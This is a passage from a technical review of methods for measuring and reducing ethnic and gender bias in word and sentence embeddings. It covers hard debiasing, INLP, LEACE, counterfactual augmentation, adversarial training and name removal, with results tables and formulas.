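$$\text{MAC}(T,\mathcal A)=\frac{1}{|T|\,|\mathcal A|}\sum_{t\in T}\;\sum_{A_j\in\mathcal A}\text{mean}_{a\in A_j}\bigl(1-\cos(t,a)\bigr)$$

*T* contains the group words, and 𝒜 contains lists of stereotypes. Despite its name, the score averages cosine distances (one minus the cosine), so it runs from 0 to 2. The goal is 1, which means the average cosine between group words and stereotypes is zero.

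| | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

Hard debiasing lowered the average cosine for ethnicity from 0.108 to 0.075 (p = 0.03), and soft debiasing lowered it to 0.015 (p < 0.001).

However, MAC does not compare groups with each other. If one group word has a cosine of 0.2 with "criminal" and another has −0.2, the score is a perfect 1 even though the groups differ. If both have 0.1, the groups are equal but the score is only 0.9. The result for ethnicity therefore shows that group words moved away from stereotypes on average, but not that the groups became more alike.

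Manzini and colleagues also tested whether the vectors were still useful for three standard tasks. When they put the hard-debiased ethnic vectors into existing systems, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) rose by 0.005 for finding names in text and 0.004 for splitting sentences into phrases, and fell by 0.012 for labelling parts of speech. Soft debiasing gave similar changes. These tasks depend mostly on grammar, so they wouldn't show whether debiasing had damaged other information in the vectors, such as information about African history.

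### Optimising the test itself

In *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) designed two methods to lower WEAT scores directly and tested them on gender, religion, and Black and white names.

*HardWEAT* neutralises words much as hard debiasing does, then places the group words at even intervals around a circle so that no group is closer than another to any attribute list. This reduced the WEAT scores to zero for all three kinds of bias in GloVe, fastText and word2vec. It also disrupted the group words' relationships with other words. On one list of word pairs, the correlation between GloVe's similarity scores and human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.63.

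*SoftWEAT* moves all of a group's words, together with their nearest neighbours, by the same amount:

$$x'=x+\lambda(n-m)$$

Here *m* is the average vector of the group's words, *n* is a vector at right angles to the main directions of the attribute lists, and λ sets how far the words move. Where several vectors may qualify as *n*, the program uses the one that lowers the WEAT scores most. In word2vec, the average ethnic effect size fell from 0.56 to 0.16 at the full setting of λ = 1. In fastText, it was 0.16 at λ = 0.4 but 0.31 at λ = 1, perhaps because words that move away from one attribute list can move towards another.

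A low WEAT score is weak evidence that a method has reduced bias if the method used WEAT to choose its changes. HardWEAT, for example, scores zero because of where it places the words. To test whether a method has reduced bias in general, researchers need names, attribute words and measures that the method didn't use.

In *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, Schlender and Spanakis (2020) independently compared methods for reducing religious bias, using WEAT, MAC and a sentiment classifier. They preferred Conceptor debiasing, which dampens bias directions instead of deleting them, to SoftWEAT and hard debiasing. Conceptor debiasing reduced measured bias by an average of 82% in word2vec, 97% in GloVe and 55% in ConceptNet vectors.

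### What remains after one direction is gone

Most debiasing methods define bias as closeness to a few group words. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that removing this closeness mostly hides the bias. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which are also stereotypically female.

An example with invented vectors shows how this can happen. Suppose each vector's first entry gives its position along the ethnic direction found from group words, and the second reflects another difference in how people write, such as whether the setting is a city or the countryside.

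| Word | Original vector | After removing the first entry and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| "rap" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| "basketball" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| "banjo" | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) |
| "hockey" | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

None of the four words now leans towards either group, so a test based on the ethnic direction finds no bias. But "rap" and "basketball" have become identical, and "banjo" and "hockey" are their exact opposites. A program that learned to favour résumés mentioning hockey would also favour those mentioning the banjo. (Real vectors have hundreds of other entries, so the effect is weaker.)

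Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern for gender in real vectors. They took the 1,000 most gender-biased words, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and clustered the debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Men's and women's names also kept significant associations with career and family, maths and arts, and science and arts. This suggests that debiasing may leave ethnic associations in place too, because names are the main signal of ethnicity.

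Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed this kind of *indirect bias*. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was one of the five occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Hard debiasing removed it from the top five, so the method reduces indirect bias in some cases, but Gonen and Goldberg's results show that much of it remains.

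Manzini and colleagues repeated part of this analysis and concluded that their method doesn't remove such clusters either, although their figures are for religion, not ethnicity. They measured how strongly a profession's original bias towards "muslim" correlated with the number of its neighbours that shared the bias. The correlation was 0.86 before debiasing and 0.71 after they removed three directions. There is no apparent geometric reason for ethnicity to behave differently, but no one has measured this directly.

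### Repeated projections

If an attribute affects many directions, a program can search for them. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, does this in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors. For two groups, the classifier is a single direction *w*, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every vector:

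$$x'=x-(w\cdot x)\,w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

In the example above, a classifier trained on the group labels would learn to add the two entries, which corresponds to the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction moves "rap" and "hockey" to (−0.1, 0.1), and "basketball" and "banjo" to (0.1, −0.1). Each point now has one word from each group, so a classifier can't tell the groups apart.

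Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of their method to GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy in separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had described almost disappeared. Ten rounds, with directions learned from data, reduced accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" reduced it only to 80.7%. However, the correlation between a profession's gender bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

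The study also includes one of the few tests related to ethnicity. A classifier predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the researchers varied the share of happy tweets that were in African American English. When 80% of the happy tweets were in the dialect, for example, only 20% of the sad tweets were, so the classifier could use dialect to predict sentiment. The gap in the table is the difference between dialects in how often the classifier recognised a tweet's true sentiment.

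| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy, before → after INLP | Gap, before → after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

INLP reduced the gap most where the shortcut was strongest, but accuracy there fell to 67%, below the 76% that the classifier reached when dialect did not predict sentiment. The method must therefore have removed information about sentiment along with the dialect. The dialect labels were assigned automatically, so some are probably wrong.

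Each round of INLP removes a dimension, and many rounds can damage the vectors. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the direction between the two groups' average vectors. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less, but INLP produced better WEAT scores.

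### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what a method must do to stop linear classifiers, and the smallest change that achieves it. Their formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average vector, *W* is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2) from the correction for anisotropy, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. *P* is a projection that keeps only the directions in which the whitened vectors correlate with group membership. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) centres and whitens a vector, extracts the part that correlates with group membership, reverses the whitening on that part, and subtracts the result from the original vector.

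For two groups, the formula simplifies. If δ is the difference between their average vectors,

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

In the four-word example, δ is (1.4, 1.4), and LEACE gives the same result as the single round of INLP. In general, LEACE needs no rounds of training. To remove information about parts of speech from BERT, LEACE took out 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP took out 360 and still left some of the information.

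#### The exact guarantee

After LEACE, every group has the same average vector. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear predictor of the group can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. (A loss is convex if the loss for an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The usual loss for training classifiers, cross-entropy, is convex.)

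The main step of the proof is to replace each of a linear predictor's outputs with the average output for its group. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the expected loss. The average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so if all the groups have the same average vector, the replacement outputs are all the same. The original predictor therefore can't have been better than a constant guess.

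The guarantee covers a classifier's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose each vector has a single entry, which is −2 or 2 in one group and −1 or 1 in the other, all equally often. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy gives each group a 50% chance for every vector. Yet a person who assigned vectors above 1.5 to the first group and the rest to the second would be right 75% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the vectors used to calculate the averages, and may not hold for new ones.

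#### Results for gender

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT vectors of short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in how often the classifier was right, combined over all professions. LEACE cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the changed vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. A company that erases an attribute and then trains its own system on the resulting vectors could therefore lose much of the benefit.

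### When ethnicity is linked to the task

One likely reason for that rebound is that LEACE equalises the average vectors of men and women overall, but not within each profession. Female and male nurses, for example, can still differ in a way the new classifier learns to use. Ravfogel and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by training each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

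He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that no method can fully solve both problems if the attribute is linked to the task. Suppose the task is to tell nurses from engineers, and 60% of one ethnic group's résumés are from nurses, compared with 30% of another's. If the vectors carry no linear information about ethnicity within each job, both groups of nurses have the same average vector, *n*, and both groups of engineers have the same average, *e*. The overall averages for the two ethnic groups are then

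$$0.6n+0.4e\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3n+0.7e$$

These differ by 0.3(*n* − *e*). Making them equal as well would require *n* = *e*, and then no linear classifier could learn to tell nurses from engineers. A developer can therefore erase ethnicity across all résumés or within each job, but doing both would also erase the linear information about jobs.

For hiring, erasing ethnic information within each job seems the better choice, since a recruiter compares nurses with other nurses. TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE proposed by He and colleagues, does this. In tests on chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, and information about the sensitive attribute (whether the patient had a chest tube) leaked only slightly more within each diagnosis. SPLINCE, an alternative, equalises the overall averages but preserves the vectors' correlation with the task. By the argument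 above, it must leave some linear information within each job. The proof for TC-LEACE applies to any vectors, but He and colleagues tested only image embeddings, so how well it works on text is unknown.

### What non-linear classifiers recover

Linear methods can leave information that non-linear classifiers, which combine a vector's entries in more complicated ways, are able to recover. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered the gender bias of words with 85.0% accuracy. A different non-linear classifier, the kind that Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so a failed attempt to recover an attribute doesn't prove that it is gone.

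*Shielded Representations* (Iskander and colleagues, 2023) adapts INLP by replacing its linear classifiers with neural networks, so that each round removes the information a network has found. LEACE's guarantee has no equivalent for non-linear classifiers in general. Belrose and colleagues suspect that such protection is impractical unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. They also note that methods built to protect against one type of non-linear classifier often fail against another.

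How much this matters depends on whether language models encode ethnicity linearly. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) trained linear classifiers and small neural networks to recognise ethnicity, gender, religion and other attributes in text embeddings. They tested models from 11 families, including BERT, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models, on eight datasets. On average, the linear classifiers did very slightly better (Cohen's *d* = 0.08).

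The neural networks did better on two datasets. One consists of tweets labelled for African American English. The other, Jigsaw, was the largest in the study, and the networks' advantage on it carried over to other datasets. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the smaller benchmarks may have too few examples for a network to show an advantage.

These results support trying linear methods first, but they don't show that linear erasure is enough, because the classifiers worked on unchanged vectors. An attribute that is easy to read linearly can also leave non-linear traces, which a neural network could detect after the linear information is removed.

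### Sentence vectors

Correcting word vectors doesn't necessarily correct sentence embeddings. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted hard debiasing to sentences. Their method, Sent-Debias, collects natural sentences that contain a group word and swaps in the words for the other groups, for example by changing "her fans" to "his fans". The differences between the resulting sentence vectors give the bias directions v₁ to v_k, and the method removes these from every sentence vector *h*:

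$$\hat h=h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

The method skips the equalising step because nobody can list all the sentences that should form pairs. For the same reason, it changes every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning.

On six gender tests with template sentences, debiasing reduced BERT's average absolute score from 0.354 to 0.256. But on one test of career and family words, the score went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger bias in the opposite direction. Averaging the BERT vectors of individually debiased words gave an average absolute score of 0.861, which is worse than leaving BERT unchanged. Using simple templates instead of natural sentences to find the bias directions gave 0.298.

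Accuracy on other tasks fell modestly, from 92.7% to 89.1% in judging the sentiment of film reviews and from 91.3% to 90.6% in deciding whether a passage answers a question. Liang and colleagues had to find the bias directions again each time they trained BERT further for a new task.

### Combined identities

Removing a direction for gender and another for ethnicity may not remove a stereotype specific to Black women. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, tried reducing the same two directions, warmth and competence, for every group. A theory from social psychology holds that people judge groups mainly by these two traits. The researchers found the directions from pairs of opposites such as "able" and "unable", then reduced them in vectors for combined identities. They built each combined vector by adding a gender word's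 vector to an ethnic word's, or by joining the two end to end.

The changed vectors mostly kept their neighbours and could still be used to solve analogies. But Kocadag and colleagues tested only whether the vectors remained useful, not whether bias fell. They note that researchers have no agreed measure of bias against combined identities in static embeddings.

Adding the vectors for "black" and "woman" would also miss a stereotype that people hold about Black women but not about Black people or women in general. The sum contains only what the two vectors already contain, and projecting it gives the same result as projecting each vector and then adding. A contextual model that processes the whole phrase could capture the stereotype, so it would be better to test such methods on sentence vectors.

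### Evidence on ethnicity

The broadest independent test of hard debiasing that includes ethnicity is *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. It applied the method to six public embeddings and six characteristics, including ethnicity, age and disability. Hard debiasing generally removed the stereotypes that WEAT had found, but biased analogies often remained and sometimes got worse, and the overall quality of the vectors often fell. A classifier could still predict words' gender associations from the debiased vectors, consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's findings.

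The table shows what researchers have tested each method on.

| Method | Ethnic test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | Group words and stereotypes; WEAT and analogies | Gender, religion, age and others |
| Soft debiasing | Group words and stereotypes | Gender, religion |
| HardWEAT and SoftWEAT | Black and white names | Gender, religion |
| INLP | Dialect of tweets | Gender |
| Single mean projection | None | Gender |
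| LEACE | None | Gender, parts of speech |
| Sent-Debias | None | Gender, religion |
| TC-LEACE | None | Attributes of images |
| Warmth and competence directions | Usefulness of vectors only | Gender, likewise |

LEACE has the strongest guarantee but has not been tested on ethnic bias. For the methods tested most directly on ethnic bias, the evidence that they work comes from MAC or WEAT scores. None of these studies measured how debiasing affects the ranking of résumés under different ethnic names.

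Applying LEACE to ethnicity would also require an ethnic label for every text or name used to calculate the averages. Its guarantee covers only the groups defined by those labels. If a tool guessed the labels from people's names, LEACE could make the averages of the labelled groups exactly equal and still leave a gap between those of the actual ethnic groups.

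## Changing the training text, the training or the input

Projection methods correct vectors after a model has produced them. Developers can also intervene earlier by changing the text the model learns from or the way it learns. Someone who has only the finished model can still change its input text.

### Swapping names and group words

*Counterfactual data augmentation* copies sentences and, in each copy, swaps a name or group word for one from another group. In the earlier example, a rare name had 8 of its 1,000 pairs with "crime", and a common name had 20 of its 10,000. If a developer copies every sentence containing either name and swaps in the other, both names have 28 pairs with "crime" out of 11,000, or 0.25%. They then have the same PMI with "crime" and with every other context. Some developers replace the original sentences instead of keeping both versions, so that the text doesn't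 grow.

A restaurant review makes as much sense about "Yitong's restaurant" as about "Sue's restaurant", but other swaps create false statements. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) describe a news report about a teacher whom a Catholic school had allegedly fired after she listed her female partner in her mother's obituary. Their program changed "catholic" to "hindu", which falsely linked Hindus to the dismissal.

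Simple word lists work poorly for ethnic swaps because "black" and "white" often just describe colours. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rewrite nearly 100,000 passages, about 15% of them to change ethnic group, and trained a language model on these rewrites to make swaps automatically. This model can change "Queen Victoria" to "King Victor", a king who never existed, and adjust every pronoun that follows. They used it to change one person's ethnic group, gender or age in each stretch of 256 tokens of RoBERTa's training text, then trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the changed text.

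| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT and SEAT, all types of bias | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| HolisticBias, ethnic | 27.3% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs, ethnic | 55.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 57.6% |

The first row gives the share of association tests with a significant result. HolisticBias counts how often a model assigns significantly different probabilities to sentences describing two groups. CrowS-Pairs counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a version that contradicts the stereotype, so the ideal is 50%.

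FairBERTa had significant results on far fewer association tests, but that row combines ethnic bias with other biases. On the two ethnic tests with the full text, one score improved by 0.8 points and the other got worse by 3.7. The larger RoBERTa is the original release, while Qian and colleagues trained the other three models themselves, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. FairBERTa did about as well as RoBERTa on six general language tasks.

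#### Why religion is harder to swap than gender

Görge and colleagues built their program into a pipeline that measures how often each group appears in a text collection, deletes strongly worded stereotypes, and then swaps words to even out the groups. They tested it for gender, age and religion, but not ethnicity, on 50 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia. They measured imbalance as the share of mentions that would have to change group for all groups to be equally common. For five religions this was 41%, because 61% of the mentions were Christian.

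They compared simple swaps, which pick a random word from a list, with checked swaps, which skip sentences about politics or history and use a language model to help choose the new word and to check the result. One person judged 100 sentences for each attribute, and also counted leaving a sentence unchanged as correct if a swap would have spoiled it.

| | Correct, simple | Correct, checked | Fall in imbalance, simple | Fall in imbalance, checked |
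|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

For religion, the developer cannot produce text that is both roughly balanced and sensible. Görge and colleagues explain that English sentences contain "he" or "she" whatever their topic, while writers seldom mention a person's religion unless it matters to the story. The same is probably true of words such as "Black" and "Asian". Personal names are more like pronouns, so they should be easier to swap, except when they belong to real people.

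The stereotype filter deleted 2.8% of the sentences that mentioned one of the groups. It wrongly flagged, for example, "he's a muslim somali immigrant", which is a plain description. A filter that often deletes sentences like this worsens the shortage of text about small groups.

### Deleting negative sentences

Brunet and colleagues showed that deleting a few well-chosen articles can reverse a WEAT score, but their method requires a specific target test. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, instead chose sentences by the attitude they express towards a group. They searched sentences from Common Crawl for 97 group words, including "arab", "black" and "white". One classifier removed uses that don't refer to people, such as "Asian cuisine", and a second labelled the remaining sentences as positive,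 neutral or negative towards the group.

The labels make word counts more informative. The words most typical of sentences about Arabs are mostly other proper names, such as "palestinian" and "israeli". Udagawa and colleagues scored each word by the smaller of two ratios. The first is how much more often the word occurs with a given group than with the average group. The second is how much more often sentences containing both the word and the group are negative than an even split would give. "Terrorist" and "bomb" then ranked at the top for Arabs. When they used positive sentences instead, the list included "generosity" and "hospitality".

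They then deleted negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The probability of "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46% of its former value, and that of "assaults" to 26%. The probability of "generosity" rose slightly. If "terrorist" stays about as common overall, its PMI with "arab" falls by ln(1/0.46), or 0.78. No one has trained a model on the reduced text, so its effect on embeddings is unknown.

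This method may achieve less than the word counts suggest, for two reasons. The first is that some of the deleted text may be worth keeping. The words typical of negative sentences about Black people include "cops", "shot", "breathe" and "misconduct", which suggests that the classifier counts reports of police violence against Black people as negative towards them. Deleting these reports would remove a true and important subject from the training text.

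The second is that the method finds group words, not names. Over 20% of the sentences that mention white people were negative, the highest share for any ethnic group, although white names have the more pleasant associations in WEAT. Writers probably call someone white mostly when race is the topic, as in a report of a racist attack. An article about someone called Emily or Jamal usually doesn't state the person's ethnic group, so the method would leave most of the text that shapes the vectors of names unchanged.

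Adding text that contradicts stereotypes is another option, but it hardly changed the religion score in the small *BhashaKritika* trial.

### Adversarial training

In *adversarial training*, an encoder turns each text into a vector, and two other parts of the network use that vector. One does the real task, such as scoring an applicant. The other, the adversary, tries to guess the applicant's group. If θ stands for the encoder's adjustable numbers, each training step changes them as follows:

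$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{group}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

Here L_task is the error on the task, L_group is the adversary's error, η is the step size, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the group. The minus sign before λ pushes the encoder towards a lower task error and a higher adversary error. Meanwhile, the adversary is trained to predict the group better, so the encoder has to keep removing new clues. A different classifier might still find clues that this adversary did not use.

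Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested this for gender with nine embedding models, from GloVe and BERT to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They left the embedding models unchanged and trained a small network on top to predict suitability scores for 24,000 artificial résumés. The scores were deliberately biased by gender, as a company's past decisions might be. They compared adversarial training with deleting names, pronouns and titles from the applicants' biographies.

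Many clues to gender remained after deletion. A classifier predicted gender correctly for 97% to 99.5% of the original résumés, depending on the embedding model, and for 75% to 80% after deletion, compared with 50% for random guessing. Gender was easiest to predict from the embeddings of OpenAI's larger model.

The table gives the range across the nine models. The ratio compares the numbers of women and men among the 100 highest-scoring applicants, and a ratio of 1 means equal numbers. The recall gap is the difference between the share of deserving men and the share of deserving women who reached the top 100. Applicants were classed as deserving using unbiased scores that were not given to the network.

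| Method | Ratio in the top 100 | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24–0.33 | 0.49–0.63 |
| Adversarial training only | 0.35–0.70 | 0.19–0.49 |
| Deletion only | 0.67–0.92 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Both | 0.64–0.89 | 0.11–0.25 |

Deletion gave a better ratio than adversarial training with every embedding model. Adding adversarial training to deletion helped with some models and hurt with others. Even after deletion, only two of the nine models reached the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

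The same collection of résumés includes scores biased by ethnicity, but Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys didn't use them. Real résumés also contain more varied clues than artificial ones. An employer who ranks résumés directly by cosine similarity has no scoring network to train, so adversarial training would have to take place inside the embedding model.

### Removing names before embedding

The simplest remedy for a model that is already trained is to delete names from a text before embedding it. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, first measured how much names affect embeddings. They made 20 versions of each of a set of short film plots, replacing the characters' names and the countries with random ones. Because the plot stayed the same, an embedding that represented only the plot would give every pair of versions a cosine similarity of 1. Across 14 models, the average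 ranged from 0.68 in a model built for search to 0.89 in Google's Gemini embedding model. The range was almost the same for book summaries.

Much of this drop has little to do with ethnicity. When Manchanda and Shivaswamy changed only the personal names in book summaries that mention no places, the average cosines were 0.73 to 0.91. When all the new names came from Spain, they were 0.78 to 0.93, and French and Indian names gave similar results. Roughly two thirds or more of the drop thus remained when the names all came from one country. The models mostly respond to the names being different, much as Seshadri and colleagues found when they swapped one white woman's name for another's. Some of the drop may also come from random names that clash with the pronouns in the text.

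Manchanda and Shivaswamy had a language model delete all names of people, places and organisations but keep pronouns and landmarks. Two texts that differ only in those names become identical, so their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1. Changing the applicant's name on a résumé therefore cannot change its rank, as long as the model deletes every name.

#### Results on two tasks

The first task used ten short texts, each with a paraphrase that changed the names and a different story that kept them. In one text, Alejandro runs out to buy a cold drink. In the paraphrase, Hiroki does so, and in the other story, Alejandro has given up buying cold drinks. A search model gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity to the original of 0.58 and the other story 0.69. Deleting the names changed these scores to 0.80 and 0.47.

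Manchanda and Shivaswamy calculated the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen different story. With the original names, this was between 0.07 and 0.71, and below 0.5 for 13 of the 14 models. Deleting the names raised it to between 0.94 and 1. Replacing them with codes such as "CHAR_A" worked slightly less well than deletion for nine of the models. The improvement is large partly because the researchers wrote the texts so that names would always point to the wrong answer, which is rare in practice.

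The second task is more realistic. It uses 100 documents, each with 16 summaries by machines and 10 by people. Each machine summary is scored by its highest cosine similarity to any of the human summaries, and the test is how well these scores match human ratings of quality. Deleting names raised the rank correlation between scores and ratings for 13 of the 14 models, for example from 0.245 to 0.327 in one version of RoBERTa. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's larger model rose only from 0.366 to 0.382 and Gemini from 0.381 to 0.390, while Voyage's model fell from 0.359 to 0.322.

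The study shows that deleting names helps models match topics. Neither task compares ethnic groups, so the study does not show that deleting names makes models treat groups more equally.

#### When deletion fails

Manchanda and Shivaswamy acknowledge that their method doesn't suit tasks where identity matters. For example, a search for Spain's residence permit rules shouldn't return Sweden's, and a search for a politician's speeches needs the politician's name. They suggest deleting only the names that a task doesn't need.

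This is difficult for résumés because an address in a mostly Black neighbourhood or a degree from a historically Black university can reveal an applicant's ethnic group as clearly as a name. Deleting all organisations and places would hide these clues, but it would also hide where the applicant studied and worked, which a recruiter needs to know. Dialect can only be removed by rewriting the text, and it had a much larger effect than names in Törnberg's audit of chat models.

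The program must also find names equally well for all groups. Differences between groups may not be a serious problem in English, but in Naous and Xu's Arabic test, Llama missed more Arab women's names than Western ones. A program with the same weakness would anonymise Western applicants more reliably than Arab ones.

### Comparing the remedies

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) tested five remedies for ethnic, religious and gender bias on the same language models. Two are the projection methods INLP and Sent-Debias. The third gives the models an extra round of training on Wikipedia text modified by counterfactual augmentation. The fourth, dropout, also uses an extra round of training on Wikipedia, but randomly switches off more of the model's connections than usual in the hope of weakening unwanted associations.

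The fifth, *Self-Debias*, changes how a model generates text. It first prompts the model with a statement that the text discriminates against a group, identifies which words this makes more likely, and then lowers their probability in the real answer.

The table shows their results for ethnic bias in BERT and GPT-2. The SEAT columns give the average absolute value of *d*. StereoSet tests which word a model rates as more likely in sentences such as "our housekeeper is ___", where "Mexican" is the stereotyped answer and "American" is the alternative. As with CrowS-Pairs, the ideal score is 50%.

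| Remedy | SEAT, BERT | SEAT, GPT-2 | StereoSet, BERT | StereoSet, GPT-2 | CrowS-Pairs, BERT | CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.448 | 57.0% | 58.9% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| Augmentation | 0.569 | 0.139 | 56.7% | 57.3% | 56.7% | 60.7% |
| Dropout | 0.554 | 0.162 | 57.1% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| INLP | 0.639 | 0.447 | 57.3% | 59.0% | 68.0% | 59.7% |
| Sent-Debias | 0.612 | 0.421 | 57.8% | 56.4% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
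| Self-Debias | – | – | 54.3% | 57.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |

Self-Debias is the only remedy that improved every score available for it, and it also improved all the religious scores for these two models. But it doesn't change the vectors, so it has no SEAT results and can't help a search engine or a program that ranks résumés by their embeddings.

INLP shows that choosing a remedy based on gender tests is risky. In BERT it cut the average gender effect from 0.620 to 0.204, but it did not usefully reduce ethnic bias and made the CrowS-Pairs score clearly worse. This may be because INLP trains its classifiers on sentences containing group words, while SEAT's ethnic tests rely heavily on names.

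Augmentation seems to work well on GPT-2's SEAT score, but dropout did nearly as well without changing the text. The two remedies also gave almost the same result for religion (0.138 and 0.134, down from 0.376). Both involve extra training on Wikipedia, which may explain most of the improvement. Meade and colleagues report no model that had this training without either remedy, so their results can't show whether it does.

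A better bias score can also mean a worse model, since a model that chose answers at random would get the ideal StereoSet score of 50%. After Sent-Debias was applied for gender, GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 30 to 65. CrowS-Pairs is also noisy, with only 105 examples on religion. On these, Sent-Debias moved GPT-2's score from 62.9% to 35.2%, which means the model then strongly preferred the sentences that contradict stereotypes.

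In 2025, Görge and colleagues repeated part of this comparison, for gender only, on three newer models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They added the missing control, a model given the same extra training on unchanged text, and much of the apparent benefit disappeared. On BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them, Llama 3.1's bias score fell from 0.112 to 0.056 after training on text with simple swaps, to 0.077 with checked swaps, and to 0.016 with unchanged text.
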